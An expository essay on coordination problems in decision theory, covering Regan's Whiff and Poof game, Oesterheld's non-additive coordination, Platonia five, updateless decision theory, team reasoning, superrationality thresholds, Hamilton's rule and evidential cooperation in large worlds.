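The philosopher Donald Regan used a starker example of this problem to criticise act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. In his *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), two agents called Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The numbers measure how good the resulting world is, so both agents have the same goal.

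| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If both push, each has done the right thing according to act-utilitarianism, since either would have reduced the value from 10 to 0 by not pushing. If neither pushes, each has also done the right thing, since either would have reduced it from 6 to 0 by pushing. Everyone can therefore follow the theory and still produce 4 units less value than they could have. Regan calls act-utilitarianism indeterminate because it is compatible with both patterns of behaviour.

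When everyone has the same goal, the best combination of actions is always an equilibrium, because if anyone could improve on it by changing her own action, it wouldn't be the best. Regan points out that other equilibria may exist, and the agents may be in one of those. The interaction term here is 10 + 6 − 0 − 0 = +16. With an additive shared goal, the agents couldn't get stuck in a worse equilibrium.

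Many people's first reaction is that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push. Regan discusses a version of this reply by the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who argued that well-meaning, rational agents who know they are on the same side will choose the actions that lead to the highest utility. Regan agrees that they should both push, but he denies that act-utilitarianism implies it. If Poof doesn't push, then under act-utilitarianism Whiff shouldn't push either, even if pushing together was obviously the better plan.

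In *Rationality, coordination, and convention* (1990), Margaret Gilbert argued more generally that philosophers often overestimate what rationality alone can achieve in coordination problems, and that rational agents won't necessarily reach even a unique outcome that all of them like best. Almost anyone in Whiff and Poof's position would push, which makes her conclusion hard to accept in their case. But pushing leads to the best outcome only if the other agent pushes too, so that outcome alone doesn't justify the choice.

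Another reply is that Whiff knows nothing about Poof, so he should treat pushing and not pushing as equally likely. He then expects 5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing. Poof can reason the same way, so both push. Regan objects that this works only because of the particular values in the example. Suppose the outcome is worth 5 if only Whiff pushes, with the other three values unchanged. Whiff now expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so he pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so he doesn't. They end up with 5, which is worse than either equilibrium.

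Regan also describes a game in which the agents get 4 if exactly one of them pushes, 3 if both do and 0 if neither does. This is the proof game with total costs, where c is 0.2 and every payoff is five times as large. It has no inferior strict equilibrium, so if both agents choose the best action given what the other does, they get 4. But Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so an argument from symmetry for one of them to push is also an argument for the other to push, and if both follow it they get 3.

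So in the first game, the agents may both choose the worse option. In the second, they miss the best outcome whenever their reasoning leads them both to the same definite answer, even if they reason without error and want the same thing.

### Oesterheld's wider use of the word

Oesterheld counts every game with a non-additive utility function as a coordination problem and refers readers to his *A Short Technical Note on Two Notions of Coordination* (2017) for how this usage relates to the standard definitions.

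There is some precedent for using "coordination" more broadly. *Concatenate Coordination and Mutual Coordination* traces how economists came to associate the word with people fitting their actions to one another's only after Schelling and the game theorists. Before that, they used it for the arrangement of parts within a larger whole. Oesterheld's use partly resembles the older one, since an agent with non-additive values cares how everyone's actions combine, even if the people acting have no wish to fit in with one another.

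His definition covers a problem that the standard one can miss when agents want to help someone else. Suppose that two mathematicians don't care whether a theorem has a proof and would each lose 0.2 by working on it. A third agent, who can't do mathematics, values having at least one proof at 1. If everyone pursues her own goals, the only equilibrium is that neither mathematician works, so this isn't a coordination game in the standard sense.

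Now suppose the mathematicians adopt a compromise that gives all three agents equal weight. The outcome is worth 0 if neither works, 0.8 if one does and 0.6 if both do. They are then playing the proof game with total costs, and each needs to know whether the other will work. This need to coordinate arises from their decision to cooperate. An analyst could predict it from the third agent's utility function, but not from the equilibria of selfish play alone.

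The wider use also includes many games in which nobody has to predict anything. If two players in Hofstadter's $5 dilemma want to maximise their combined winnings, they get $6 if both cooperate, $5 if one does and $2 if neither does. The interaction term of this sum is 6 + 2 − 5 − 5 = −2. But cooperating adds $3 if the other player defects and $1 if the other player cooperates, so each should cooperate regardless. If a lone defector's prize rises to $10, the combined winnings are $6, $10 and $2. Each player should then defect if the other cooperates and cooperate if the other defects, so each has to predict the other's choice. Oesterheld's definition doesn't distinguish the two cases.

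Non-additive games even include games of pure conflict. In matching pennies, each of two players shows one side of a coin. The first player wins $1 from the second if the sides match and pays her $1 if they don't. The interaction term is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = +4 for the first player and −4 for the second. Each player wants to be unpredictable, unlike Schelling's players, who want to be predictable. If the two players adopted a compromise with equal weights, their interaction terms would cancel, and every outcome would be worth 0.

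When agents have agreed on a compromise utility function, its interaction term is a better guide than the interaction terms of their individual utility functions. But an agent needs to know what the others are doing only if that term is large enough to change her best action.

The interaction terms in the table below are for the first player, whose utility function is additive if the term is zero. The table lists only equilibria in which no player randomises. Every game with two such equilibria also has a third in mixed strategies.

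| Game | Interaction term | Equilibria without randomising | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two $10 donors who both want the charity to have more | 0 | 1 | None |
| Prisoner's dilemma, $4 for a lone defector | 0 | 1 | Each wants to be the lone defector |
| Prisoner's dilemma, $5 for a lone defector | −1 | 1 | Each wants to be the lone defector |
| Matching pennies | +4 | 0 | Complete |
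| Lunch at McDonald's or Wendy's | +2 | 2 | None |
| Driving on the right or left | +20 | 2 | None |
| Whiff and Poof, first game | +16 | 2, one worse for both | None |
| Bach or Stravinsky | +3 | 2 | Over which concert to attend |
| Chicken | −2 | 2 | Over who swerves |
| One proof, each counts her own cost | −1 | 2 | Over who works |
| One proof, both count the total cost | −1 | 2 | None |

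## How agents with a shared goal can divide the work without talking

Agents who maximise the same compromise utility function agree about which outcomes are best, but each may still not know what to do. Oesterheld illustrates this with Platonia five, a game he adapted from one of Hofstadter's. An oil trillionaire writes to 20 people who reason alike and can't communicate. Each may send back a telegram. If exactly five do, those five get a billion dollars each; otherwise nobody gets anything. The winners aren't allowed to share the money.

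A player who cares only about her own bank balance and ignores any correlation between her choice and the others' will send her telegram, because it wins her a billion dollars if exactly four others reply and never costs her anything. If all 20 players reason like this, they all get nothing.

Suppose they adopt a compromise instead. They are in identical positions, so the natural compromise utility function is the sum of their winnings, which is five billion dollars if exactly five reply and zero otherwise. One player's telegram is now worth five billion if four others reply, minus five billion if five others do, and nothing in any other case. There are 15,504 possible groups of five, and the function rates them all equally, so it doesn't help the players work out which five should reply.

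### One probability for everyone

If players who reason alike all reach the same definite answer, they send either 20 telegrams or none. Oesterheld therefore has each player reply with some probability p, independently of the others. The chance that exactly five reply is then

15,504 × p⁵ × (1 − p)¹⁵.

This expression is largest when p = 1/4, where the slope of its logarithm, 5/p − 15/(1 − p), is zero. Each player can therefore toss two coins and reply only if both land heads. The group then wins the prize about 20% of the time, and each player has about a 5% chance of being one of the winners. If someone could choose the five players who reply, each player's chance would be 25%.

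If exactly k of n players have to act, the best probability for each player to act is k/n, so that the right number act on average. In Hofstadter's original game, only one of the 20 players may reply. If each replies with the best probability, 1/20, the group succeeds about 38% of the time.

The same method works for a group that wants one proof of a theorem. Suppose n agents could each find a proof for certain, having at least one is worth 1, and each agent who works on it costs the group c. If each works with probability p, the chance that nobody works is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected shared utility is

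1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − cnp.

Setting the slope to zero gives (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c. The left side is the chance that no other agent works, which is also the expected benefit of one more agent's effort. At the best p, this benefit equals the cost. For ten agents and a cost of 0.05, p is about 0.28.

| Arrangement | Expected number working | Chance of a proof | Shared utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody works | 0 | 0% | 0 |
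| Everybody works | 10 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Each works with probability 0.28 | 2.8 | 96% | 0.82 |
| One assigned agent works | 1 | 100% | 0.95 |

Randomising recovers most of the value, but it yields 0.13 less than assigning the work. About 0.04 of the gap comes from the chance that nobody works, and about 0.09 from having more workers than needed.

If each agent instead counts only her own effort, her expected utility is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − cp, and superrational agents choose the p that solves n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c, about 0.45 in this example. They are more likely to work because the proof is now worth 1 to each of ten people, while each person's effort lowers only her own utility, by 0.05. Each agent's expected utility is about 0.975, compared with 0.95 if they all used 0.28.

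Oesterheld gives two more cases of this kind. In one, superrational citizens would each rather not spend the time to vote, but an unpopular minority wins if they all stay at home. In the other, there may be a hard-to-find way to "reprogram" parts of the multiverse, using up a resource that all civilisations share. One civilisation that finds the method can exploit it fully, so others that find it add nothing. A civilisation can use the compromise utility function to decide how to apply the method once it has it, but not to decide whether to spend its resources looking.

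### Copies can match but not differ

The players in Platonia five have to randomise because they think alike. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, a post on an online forum, illustrates the difficulty with two games that you play against an exact copy of yourself. Each of you picks heads or tails. In the matching game, you both get 1 if you pick the same side and nothing otherwise. You might pick heads because it comes first in the alphabet. Your copy does the same for the same reason, and you both win.

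In the anti-matching game, you and your copy each pick heads or tails, and you both get 1 only if you pick different sides. Any reason you find for picking heads also leads your copy to pick heads, so the best you can do is toss a coin and win half the time. This assumes the two coins fall independently. If your surroundings are identical in every detail, the coins land the same way and you always lose.

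The two games differ only in what one player's options are called. Swapping the labels on your copy's heads and tails turns the matching game into the anti-matching game and changes the interaction term from +2 to −2. Classical game theory treats them as the same game, but superrational players win one and can't reliably win the other. The post concludes that the reasoning is correct in both games, and that no account of rationality could remove the difference. One reader replied that agreeing on something and breaking a symmetry are different problems in distributed computing, so it's unsurprising that a method solves only one of them.

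The reader's reply seems right, because the copies' success at matching depends on both attaching the same names to the same options, and those names aren't part of the payoffs. Without shared names, the copies lose this advantage. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (2026) considers players who have no prior preference between two actions and whose strategies must stay the same if the actions swap names. Without communication, the only such strategy is to choose each action half the time, so two players match half the time.

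Agents in larger groups can also choose the same task. Suppose N identical agents each pick one of N tasks at random. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on teams of learning agents, the chance that a given agent picks the same task as at least one other is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ⁻¹, which approaches 63% as N grows.

Agents who can exchange even one message do much better. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) studied software agents that share a single learned policy. In their method, each agent draws a random number and broadcasts it, and the agents use the ranking of the numbers to take different roles. These agents won the anti-matching game every time, while agents whose policies lacked this step won about half the time.

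Agents can also divide the work by using feedback instead of messages. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (Zhang, Combes and Yang, 2026) describes a rule called musical chairs, in which each user keeps trying random channels until it receives a reward, which shows that nobody else is on the same channel. Civilisations out of reach of one another cannot use this rule because they cannot detect when they have made the same choice, and they cannot broadcast numbers to one another either.

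### Choosing a rule before seeing your number

In a second version of Platonia five, the trillionaire numbers the players from 1 to 20 and prints each player's number on the back of her letter. Before turning their letters over, all the players can resolve to reply only if their number is 5 or lower. Exactly five telegrams then arrive, and each player starts with a 25% chance of winning.

No player has a reason to abandon this plan after seeing her number. Player 3 would lose a billion dollars by staying silent, and player 12 would gain nothing by replying, since hers would be the sixth telegram.

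Suppose someone copies you and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if they choose differently. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, argued in "Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy" that your reasoning can go wrong if you wait until you have seen your number. Once you know you are number 1, you would ask what your choice implies about your copy's.

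If your choosing A implies that she chooses A, then by symmetry the same is true of B, and you get nothing either way. If your choosing A implies that she chooses B, then by symmetry your choosing B implies that she chooses A. Both options now look equally good, so you might as well pick A. But she reasons the same way and also picks A.

Dai's solution is to choose a whole rule first and apply it to your number afterwards. There are four possible rules:

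- always choose A
- always choose B
- choose A if you are number 1 and B if you are number 2
- choose B if you are number 1 and A if you are number 2

The last two rules earn $10 for each copy. If both copies break ties by choosing the tied rule listed first, they both adopt the third rule, which sends them to different options.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the general procedure. For every possible rule f, the agent computes

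EU(f) = sum over possible histories E of M(f, E) × U(E),

where U(E) is the value of history E and M(f, E) is the weight she gives to its happening if she implements f. She picks the rule f* with the highest total, and only then looks at her input X and does f*(X).

This makes good rules reachable, but it doesn't determine which of several equally good rules to follow. Exact copies automatically break ties the same way, but agents who are only similar may not. In the numbered game, 15,504 rules work equally well if everyone follows the same one. If 19 players use the numbers 1 to 5 and one player uses 16 to 20, the plan fails whenever her own number is in either range, which is half the time.

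The trillionaire can make sure that no two players share a number, but distant civilisations have nobody to do this for them. A civilisation could derive a number from some feature of its own star, but if these features vary independently, this is equivalent to choosing a number at random. Even unique numbers can go out of date. *Position* points out that fixed roles solve only the static problem, and fail when the best assignment depends on facts that no single agent observes. For example, a rule that leaves the proof to civilisation number 1 is useless if that civilisation has collapsed.

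### Focal points and shared signals

The numbers 1 to 5 are a better choice than 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12 because other players are more likely to think of them. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. When Schelling asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City, the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Oesterheld notes that a focal point is useful even if your choice isn't correlated with anyone else's, as long as you believe many others will use it.

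Some focal points rest on convention, such as driving on the right. These are useless to agents with no common history. Oesterheld compares such agents to two people from unknown societies who meet in a narrow alley and don't know which side to pass on.

Other ways of coordinating depend only on the structure of the problem. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, discuss a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. Nine levers give a reward of 1 if both players pull the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. If the levers have no labels, players who aim for 1 pick the same lever only one time in nine, but both can identify the tenth lever by its different reward and get 0.9 for certain. This requires no shared culture, so civilisations that had never met could do the same.

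But a game's structure doesn't always single out one option. Treutlein and colleagues proved that an algorithm proposed for such games can fail when several solutions are equally good. It becomes optimal if all the players break ties by the same arbitrary rule, but the research was trying to avoid relying on arbitrary agreements of this kind.

Dividing work is harder still, because the agents need a focal point that picks out an agent instead of an option. The rule "the oldest civilisation should prove the theorem" stands out enough to be a focal point, but civilisations can't follow it because none can tell whether it is the oldest. When people in a room want a window open, the person nearest it usually opens it, and this works because everyone can see who that is.

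A random signal can decide who replies without singling anyone out in advance. Suppose a device picks five of the 20 players at random and privately signals to each player whether to reply. If everyone obeys, they always win, and nobody gains by disobeying. Signals that nobody gains by disobeying form a correlated equilibrium, a concept that the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A traffic light can coordinate the two drivers in Chicken in the same way. If it signals one of them to go straight and the other to swerve, with equal chances for each, they never crash and each can expect (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, compared with 2 in the mixed equilibrium.

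Shared randomness alone can't separate identical agents, as Zhang and colleagues note, because agents that see the same random number and apply the same rule to it all do the same thing. Agents with distinct labels can use the shared number to assign themselves roles, but agents without labels need private signals that differ in the right way. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a channel always gives one of two users a 0 and the other a 1, whatever they send. This separates them immediately, although neither can use the channel to tell the other anything.

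Two explorers could arrange this before they part by sealing a black card and a white card in separate envelopes and taking one each. Civilisations with no common past could not prepare in this way. They could use the digits of π as a shared random sequence if they agreed on a base and a starting place, but they would all read the same digits, so they still would not know who should do what.

Shared randomness can still help agents who need to match. *Buridan's ass in coordination games* describes two players who each get 1 if both choose X, u if both choose Y, and nothing if they differ. Each sees u with a small independent error. If u is close to 1, one player may see 0.99 and choose X while the other sees 1.01 and chooses Y. If the players randomise independently, then for any strategies they use, there is some value of u at which their expected payoff is at least half a unit short of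 the best outcome.

Two players who share a random number can come close to the best outcome for every value of u. The number sets a threshold, and each player chooses Y if their observation of u is above it. Because their observations are nearly equal, they seldom fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Readers of the post objected that players who know how likely each value of u is, and care only about their average result, could fix a threshold in advance. Shared randomness helps only if the players want a guarantee that holds for every value of u.

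Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, proved that players don't always need a device. If it is common knowledge that they all maximise expected utility, and their beliefs differ only because they have different information, then the outcome is a correlated equilibrium, with their information serving as the signal. The outcome can still be bad, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, including the one in Platonia five where everybody replies and nobody wins.

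### Improving on the common strategy

If agents have no labels, messages or private signals to tell them apart, they are left with the best strategy that all of them can follow at once. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that no agent can improve on this strategy by departing from it alone, provided that everyone has the same payoff and agents in equivalent positions follow the same strategy. The result also holds for a strategy that is only locally optimal, meaning that no small change made by all equivalent agents together would improve it.

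The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one of n equivalent agents could raise the team's payoff by g if she alone switched to some action. Now suppose all n agents instead shift a tiny probability ε towards that action. The chance that exactly one of them switches is about nε, and the chance that two or more do is far smaller, of order ε². The team's expected payoff therefore rises by about nεg, so the original strategy wasn't locally optimal.

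For example, if each of the ten agents who want a proof works on it with probability about 0.28, the chance that none of the other nine works is 0.05. The expected gain from working then equals the 0.05 an agent gives up by working, so no agent can do better by working more or less often.

The theorem doesn't cover the agents who count only their own effort, because their payoffs differ. When each works with the superrational probability of 0.45, the chance that nobody else works is 0.005. Each would gain by resting if her choice were uncorrelated with the others', so only the correlation gives her a reason to keep to the strategy.

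The agents don't have to be identical for the theorem to apply. Emmons and colleagues point out that the choice of plans is symmetric if the agents all have the same chances and must choose before they know where they will start or what they will be able to do. The numbered players are also in this position before they turn their letters over.

But a strategy that no agent can improve alone may still be far from the best the team could do. In one of their examples, two self-driving taxis can each serve a group going home or a group going to work. The team gets 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. If each taxi tosses a coin to choose, the team gets 1.5 on average. As long as one taxi does this, the average stays at 1.5 whatever the other does, but the team could get 2 if both changed their strategies.

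Emmons and colleagues also proved that, outside certain degenerate games, the best common strategy resists small joint changes only if it involves no randomising. They randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. The best common strategy they found involved randomising in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game.

This kind of instability may matter less to agents who never meet. If one taxi notices that the other has started to favour the trip home, it should always drive to work. A civilisation that can't see its partners' behaviour changing has no such reason to change its own.

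However, randomising isn't always the best common strategy. In another of the paper's examples, ten robots get 1 if they all choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise. If each robot chooses b with probability 1/10 and c with probability 9/10, they succeed only 39% of the time. The divided plan is worth attempting only if its reward exceeds about 2.6, so here they should all choose a.

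Finding a suitable strategy can also be hard. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* that, for teams, computing an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries is in general as hard as the problems that gradient descent solves. Gradient descent improves a solution in small steps and can take a very long time in the worst case.

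### Reasoning as a team

Superrational agents follow a common strategy because their choices are evidence about one another. Some philosophers, economists and psychologists justify following a common strategy without relying on such evidence. *Team reasoning* (Colman and Gold, 2017) reviews theories in which people sometimes ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" A team reasoner looks for the outcome that is best for the group, works out her own part in it and plays that part.

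Its standard example is Hi-Lo, in which two players each get 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Almost everyone chooses High, but this is hard to explain with ordinary game theory because High is the best choice only if the other player also chooses it. The same is true of pushing the button in Whiff and Poof's case.

The fact that High stands out isn't enough to justify choosing it. Colman and Gold cite Gilbert's argument that an option's prominence gives a player no reason to choose it unless she has a separate reason to expect the other player to choose it. A team reasoner doesn't face this problem, because she starts from the pair of choices that is best for both players.

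Team reasoning works well in Hi-Lo because one outcome is better than all the others. Colman and Gold concede that it may not be feasible when no outcome is uniquely best for the group. The anti-matching game has two best outcomes and Platonia five has 15,504, so the question "What should we do?" has no single answer in either game.

A team reasoner could look for the best common strategy instead of the best outcome. In Platonia five, the only best common strategy is to reply with probability 1/4. But in the matching game, "always heads" and "always tails" are equally good, so a team without a shared way of breaking ties again can't coordinate on one of them.

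Team reasoners also need to consider whether the others are reasoning as a team, and theorists disagree about how to do this. The economist Robert Sugden holds that people should reason as a team only if they have assurance that the others will too. Distant civilisations can't assure one another, but evidence that the others reason in similar ways might serve instead.

In the economist Michael Bacharach's theory, team reasoners assign a probability to each of the others joining in, and choose whatever is best for the group given that probability. In the $5 prisoner's dilemma, his team reasoner cooperates even if she is sure that the other player will defect, because the pair then gets $5 in total instead of $2. Sugden's team reasoner would not cooperate in that case, because she would be paying for a benefit that goes entirely to the other player.

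### Coordination for agents with additive values

As Oesterheld warns, agents whose own values are additive still have to coordinate if their compromise includes someone else's wish for a single proof.

Suppose ten civilisations of total utilitarians have no interest in the theorem, but their compromise includes one distant agent who wants it proved. The compromise gives her wish enough weight to make a proof worth 1. Each civilisation can either find a proof for certain or create well-being that the compromise values at 0.05. A civilisation that works on the proof therefore gives up 0.05, as in the earlier proof problem, and the best probability of working on it is again 0.28.

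Their lack of coordination also leaves them worse off by their own standards. If one of them were assigned to work, they would give up 0.05 of well-being between them. When each works with probability 0.28, they expect to give up about 0.14.

The problem arises only if the proof is worth at least 0.05 under the compromise. Below that, creating well-being is always the better choice, so no civilisation has to consider what the others do.

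The total utilitarians could leave the proof-seeker out of the compromise, though Oesterheld expects that others would then be more likely to leave out the total utilitarians. But everyone might follow a narrower rule of excluding only agents with non-additive values, which would never exclude a total utilitarian. His argument therefore needs a broader correlation, in which the total utilitarians' decision to exclude a partner whose values are awkward to serve makes it more likely that other agents exclude partners for different reasons. Additive agents whose values are obscure or hard to satisfy would have the most to lose from that.

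## What an agent must predict about the others

Plans for dividing the work, such as replying to the trillionaire with probability 1/4, assume that everyone reasons alike, but an agent facing a real stranger can't be sure of that. She has to estimate the probability that the stranger's choice is tied to hers, and may also have to guess what the stranger will do if it isn't. Buhler (2022) asks how similar two players must be before they should cooperate, in *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. A companion document, the *Appendix*, gives the calculation for a player who is unsure.

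### Two guesses about Bob

Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma once, without contact, and Alice accepts superrationality. Let α be her probability that Bob's choice is tied to hers, so that he does whatever she does. Let Γ be her probability that he cooperates if his choice is not tied to hers. Then

P(Bob cooperates, given that Alice cooperates) = α + (1 − α)Γ,

P(Bob cooperates, given that Alice defects) = (1 − α)Γ.

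In the dilemma where a lone defector gets $4, Alice's expected payoffs are

cooperating: 3 × [α + (1 − α)Γ] = 3α + 3(1 − α)Γ,

defecting: 4 × (1 − α)Γ + 1 × [1 − (1 − α)Γ] = 1 + 3(1 − α)Γ.

Both lines end with the same term, so Alice only needs to compare 3α with 1. She should cooperate if α is greater than 1/3, whatever Γ is.

If a lone defector gets $5, cooperating is worth the same as before, but defecting is now worth 1 + 4(1 − α)Γ. Cooperating is better if 3α > 1 + (1 − α)Γ, which rearranges to

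α > (Γ + 1)/(Γ + 3).

This threshold is 1/3 if an untied Bob would certainly defect, 3/7 if he is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and 1/2 if he would certainly cooperate. Alice is therefore more willing to cooperate when she thinks an untied Bob is less likely to. Suppose she puts α at 0.4. If she thinks an untied Bob would cooperate with 10% probability, she expects $1.38 from cooperating and $1.24 from defecting, so she cooperates. If she thinks the probability is 90%, she expects $2.82 from cooperating and $3.16 from defecting, so she defects.

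Alice has to weigh what she gains by cooperating if Bob's choice is tied to hers against what she loses if it isn't. If it is tied, cooperating takes them both from $1 to $3, a gain of $2. If it isn't, cooperating in the $4 dilemma costs her $1 whether he cooperates or defects, so she doesn't need to predict which he will do. In the $5 dilemma it costs her $1 if he defects and $2 if he cooperates, or 1 + Γ dollars on average, where Γ is the probability that he cooperates.

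The same comparison works for any prisoner's dilemma. Alice should cooperate if

α × [u(both cooperate) − u(neither cooperates)] > (1 − α) × (L − ΓI),

where L is what cooperating costs her against a defector and I is the interaction term. When utility is additive, I is zero and Γ disappears. The threshold for α is then the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit of the other player's cooperation, which is 1/3 in the $4 dilemma.

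Buhler credits Treutlein with suggesting that additivity explains the difference between the two games. The *Appendix* proves that Γ never matters in an additive prisoner's dilemma, but leaves open whether it always matters in a non-additive one. The inequality above shows that it does, because the threshold rises with Γ when I is negative and falls when I is positive. For example, if a lone defector gets $3.50, I is +0.5 and the threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/5 as Γ goes from 0 to 1.

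Oesterheld reaches the same threshold for two agents. If each matches the other's choice 80% of the time, α is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit must be more than five-thirds of the cost.

When Γ does matter, nobody has a good method for estimating it, and the *Appendix* lists this as an open question. An untied Bob may be making the same calculation about Alice, in which case his choice depends on his guess about what an untied Alice would do. Alice and Bob then face Schelling's problem of guessing at each other's guesses, even though defecting is dominant for both.

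With many players, an agent with an additive utility function can ignore everyone whose choice is independent of hers. Treutlein divides agents into superrational cooperators and the rest, and assumes that the two groups choose independently. The rest then contribute the same whichever action a cooperator takes, so their contribution doesn't affect which action she prefers. He doubts that the assumption is entirely realistic, because a cooperator might think her own cooperation makes the others' defection more likely.

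### The same algebra in evolution

Biologists have argued for decades about Hamilton's rule, an inequality with the same structure. W. D. Hamilton published it in 1964. It holds that natural selection favours helping a relative if rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings.

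In a simple model, two animals meet, and with probability r they have inherited the same behaviour from a common ancestor. Otherwise the partner is a random member of the population, in which a share p cooperate. Suppose also that each animal gets an extra payoff d when both cooperate. Compared with an animal in a meeting where nobody cooperates, the average gains are

cooperator: (b + d) × [r + (1 − r)p] − c,

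defector: b × (1 − r)p.

Cooperators leave more offspring if the difference is positive:

rb − c + d[r + (1 − r)p] > 0.

David Queller added a term of this kind to Hamilton's rule in 1985. His condition is the same as Alice's, with r in place of α and p in place of Γ, where d is the interaction term. The $5 dilemma is the case where b = 4, c = 1 and d = −1. If d is zero, p drops out and the condition reduces to Hamilton's original rule.

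If d isn't zero, the same behaviour can spread in one population and die out in another. Let b = 3 and c = 1. Under the original rule, half-siblings shouldn't help each other, because rb is only 0.75. But if d is +0.5, helping spreads among them once more than a third of the population helps. Full siblings should help under the same rule, because rb is 1.5, but if d is −0.75, helping spreads only until a third of the population helps.

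Archetti, Scheuring and Yu (2020), in *The Non-Tragedy of the Non-Linear Commons*, argue that additive benefits do not exist in biology. They know of no natural case in which each contribution to a shared good adds the same amount. For example, the effect of a growth factor on cells usually follows an S-shaped curve, and a few sentries can be enough to spot a predator for the whole group. They conclude that cooperation can persist even among unrelated animals, without punishment or reward.

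In the simplest case Archetti and colleagues consider, a benefit appears only if enough animals contribute. Suppose three unrelated animals can hunt together, any two can bring down the prey, and each animal that joins in loses 0.32 of what the prey is worth to it. If a share p of the population hunts, joining in makes a difference only when exactly one of the other two joins, which has probability 2p(1 − p). This exceeds 0.32 when p is between 20% and 80%. Below 20% the hunters die out, and from any higher starting point the population settles at 80% hunters and 20% free-riders. Archetti and colleagues accept that relatedness is still needed where helping requires an extreme sacrifice, as for sterile worker insects.

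Researchers disagree about whether Hamilton's rule holds only when the effects of helping are additive. Matthijs van Veelen is prominent among those who argue that it does. Defenders of the rule, including Andy Gardner, Stuart West and Geoff Wild in *The Genetical Theory of Kin Selection* (2011), reply that it is fully general if b and c are average effects. To find these averages, you fit a linear regression that predicts an animal's number of offspring from its own behaviour and its partner's in the actual population.

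For the full siblings with d = −0.75, these averages are as follows.

| Share who help | Average benefit | Average cost | r × benefit | Helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 1.375 | Spreads |
| One third | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | Holds steady |
| Close to 1 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 | Declines |

The generalised rule gives the right answer in every row, but the benefit and cost now change with p, so you can't calculate them without knowing how many animals help. Critics object that such a rule describes selection in a given population but doesn't predict it from the payoffs. Defenders value it as a common way of dividing selection into direct and indirect effects. They can add that when a mutation changes behaviour only slightly, the interaction is usually negligible and the simple rule is a good approximation.

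Alice could do the same thing by defining the cost of cooperating in the $5 dilemma as its average, 1 + Γ. Her rule would then look as simple as the additive one, but she would still have to estimate Γ to use it. Natural selection doesn't require such an estimate, because p affects how many offspring the animals have whether or not anything knows its value.

### Are agents tied to those with different values?

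If utility is additive, Alice doesn't need to estimate Γ, but she still needs α. In Buhler's analysis, she should think that Bob's choice is tied to hers only if they have compatible decision theories, process evidence in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. One reader objected that only their beliefs should matter, however they arrived at them. Buhler replied that the beliefs could be false. If Bob is a machine that always cooperates, Alice may believe that their choices are tied, but he would cooperate even if she defected.

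Buhler later argued that such ties are fragile. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), which carries a warning that it might not reflect Buhler's current views, points out that a person's reaction to an argument can depend on her mood or on who presents it. Even two versions of Alice on different days might not be tied. Animals that look and behave alike usually do so because of common ancestry, and only occasionally because of convergent evolution. Buhler expects similar decisions to arise in the same way, so the agents tied to Alice would either roughly share her values or have values she can hardly predict.

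DiGiovanni (2025) raises a closely related doubt in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. ECL requires partners with different values, since agents who share your values are already promoting those values. But on DiGiovanni's model of decision-making, agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, ECL may give humans and early AI systems little practical guidance.

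Oesterheld anticipated the worry that our decisions correlate only with those of near-copies of ourselves. He replied that a decision theory tells an agent how to pursue its goals, not which goals to have. In his example, sadists play a donation game in which the prize is time to torture someone. Cooperating still gets each of them more of what they want, so they have the same reason to accept superrationality as anyone else. He also noted that the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik both reject purely causal decision theory, although their values differ significantly.

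These examples show that people can share a decision theory without sharing values, but they don't show that those people's decisions are strongly correlated. Yudkowsky and Tomasik could agree about decision theory and still react differently to a particular argument for helping strangers. Oesterheld accepts that values and ways of deciding may be correlated to some extent, but doubts that the correlation is strong enough to make ECL much less relevant.

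He also considers whether some agents might tend to do the opposite of what we do, so that our cooperating makes theirs less likely. In a large group, this can't be strongly true of most pairs. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. Positive correlations have no such limit, since everyone can match everyone else.

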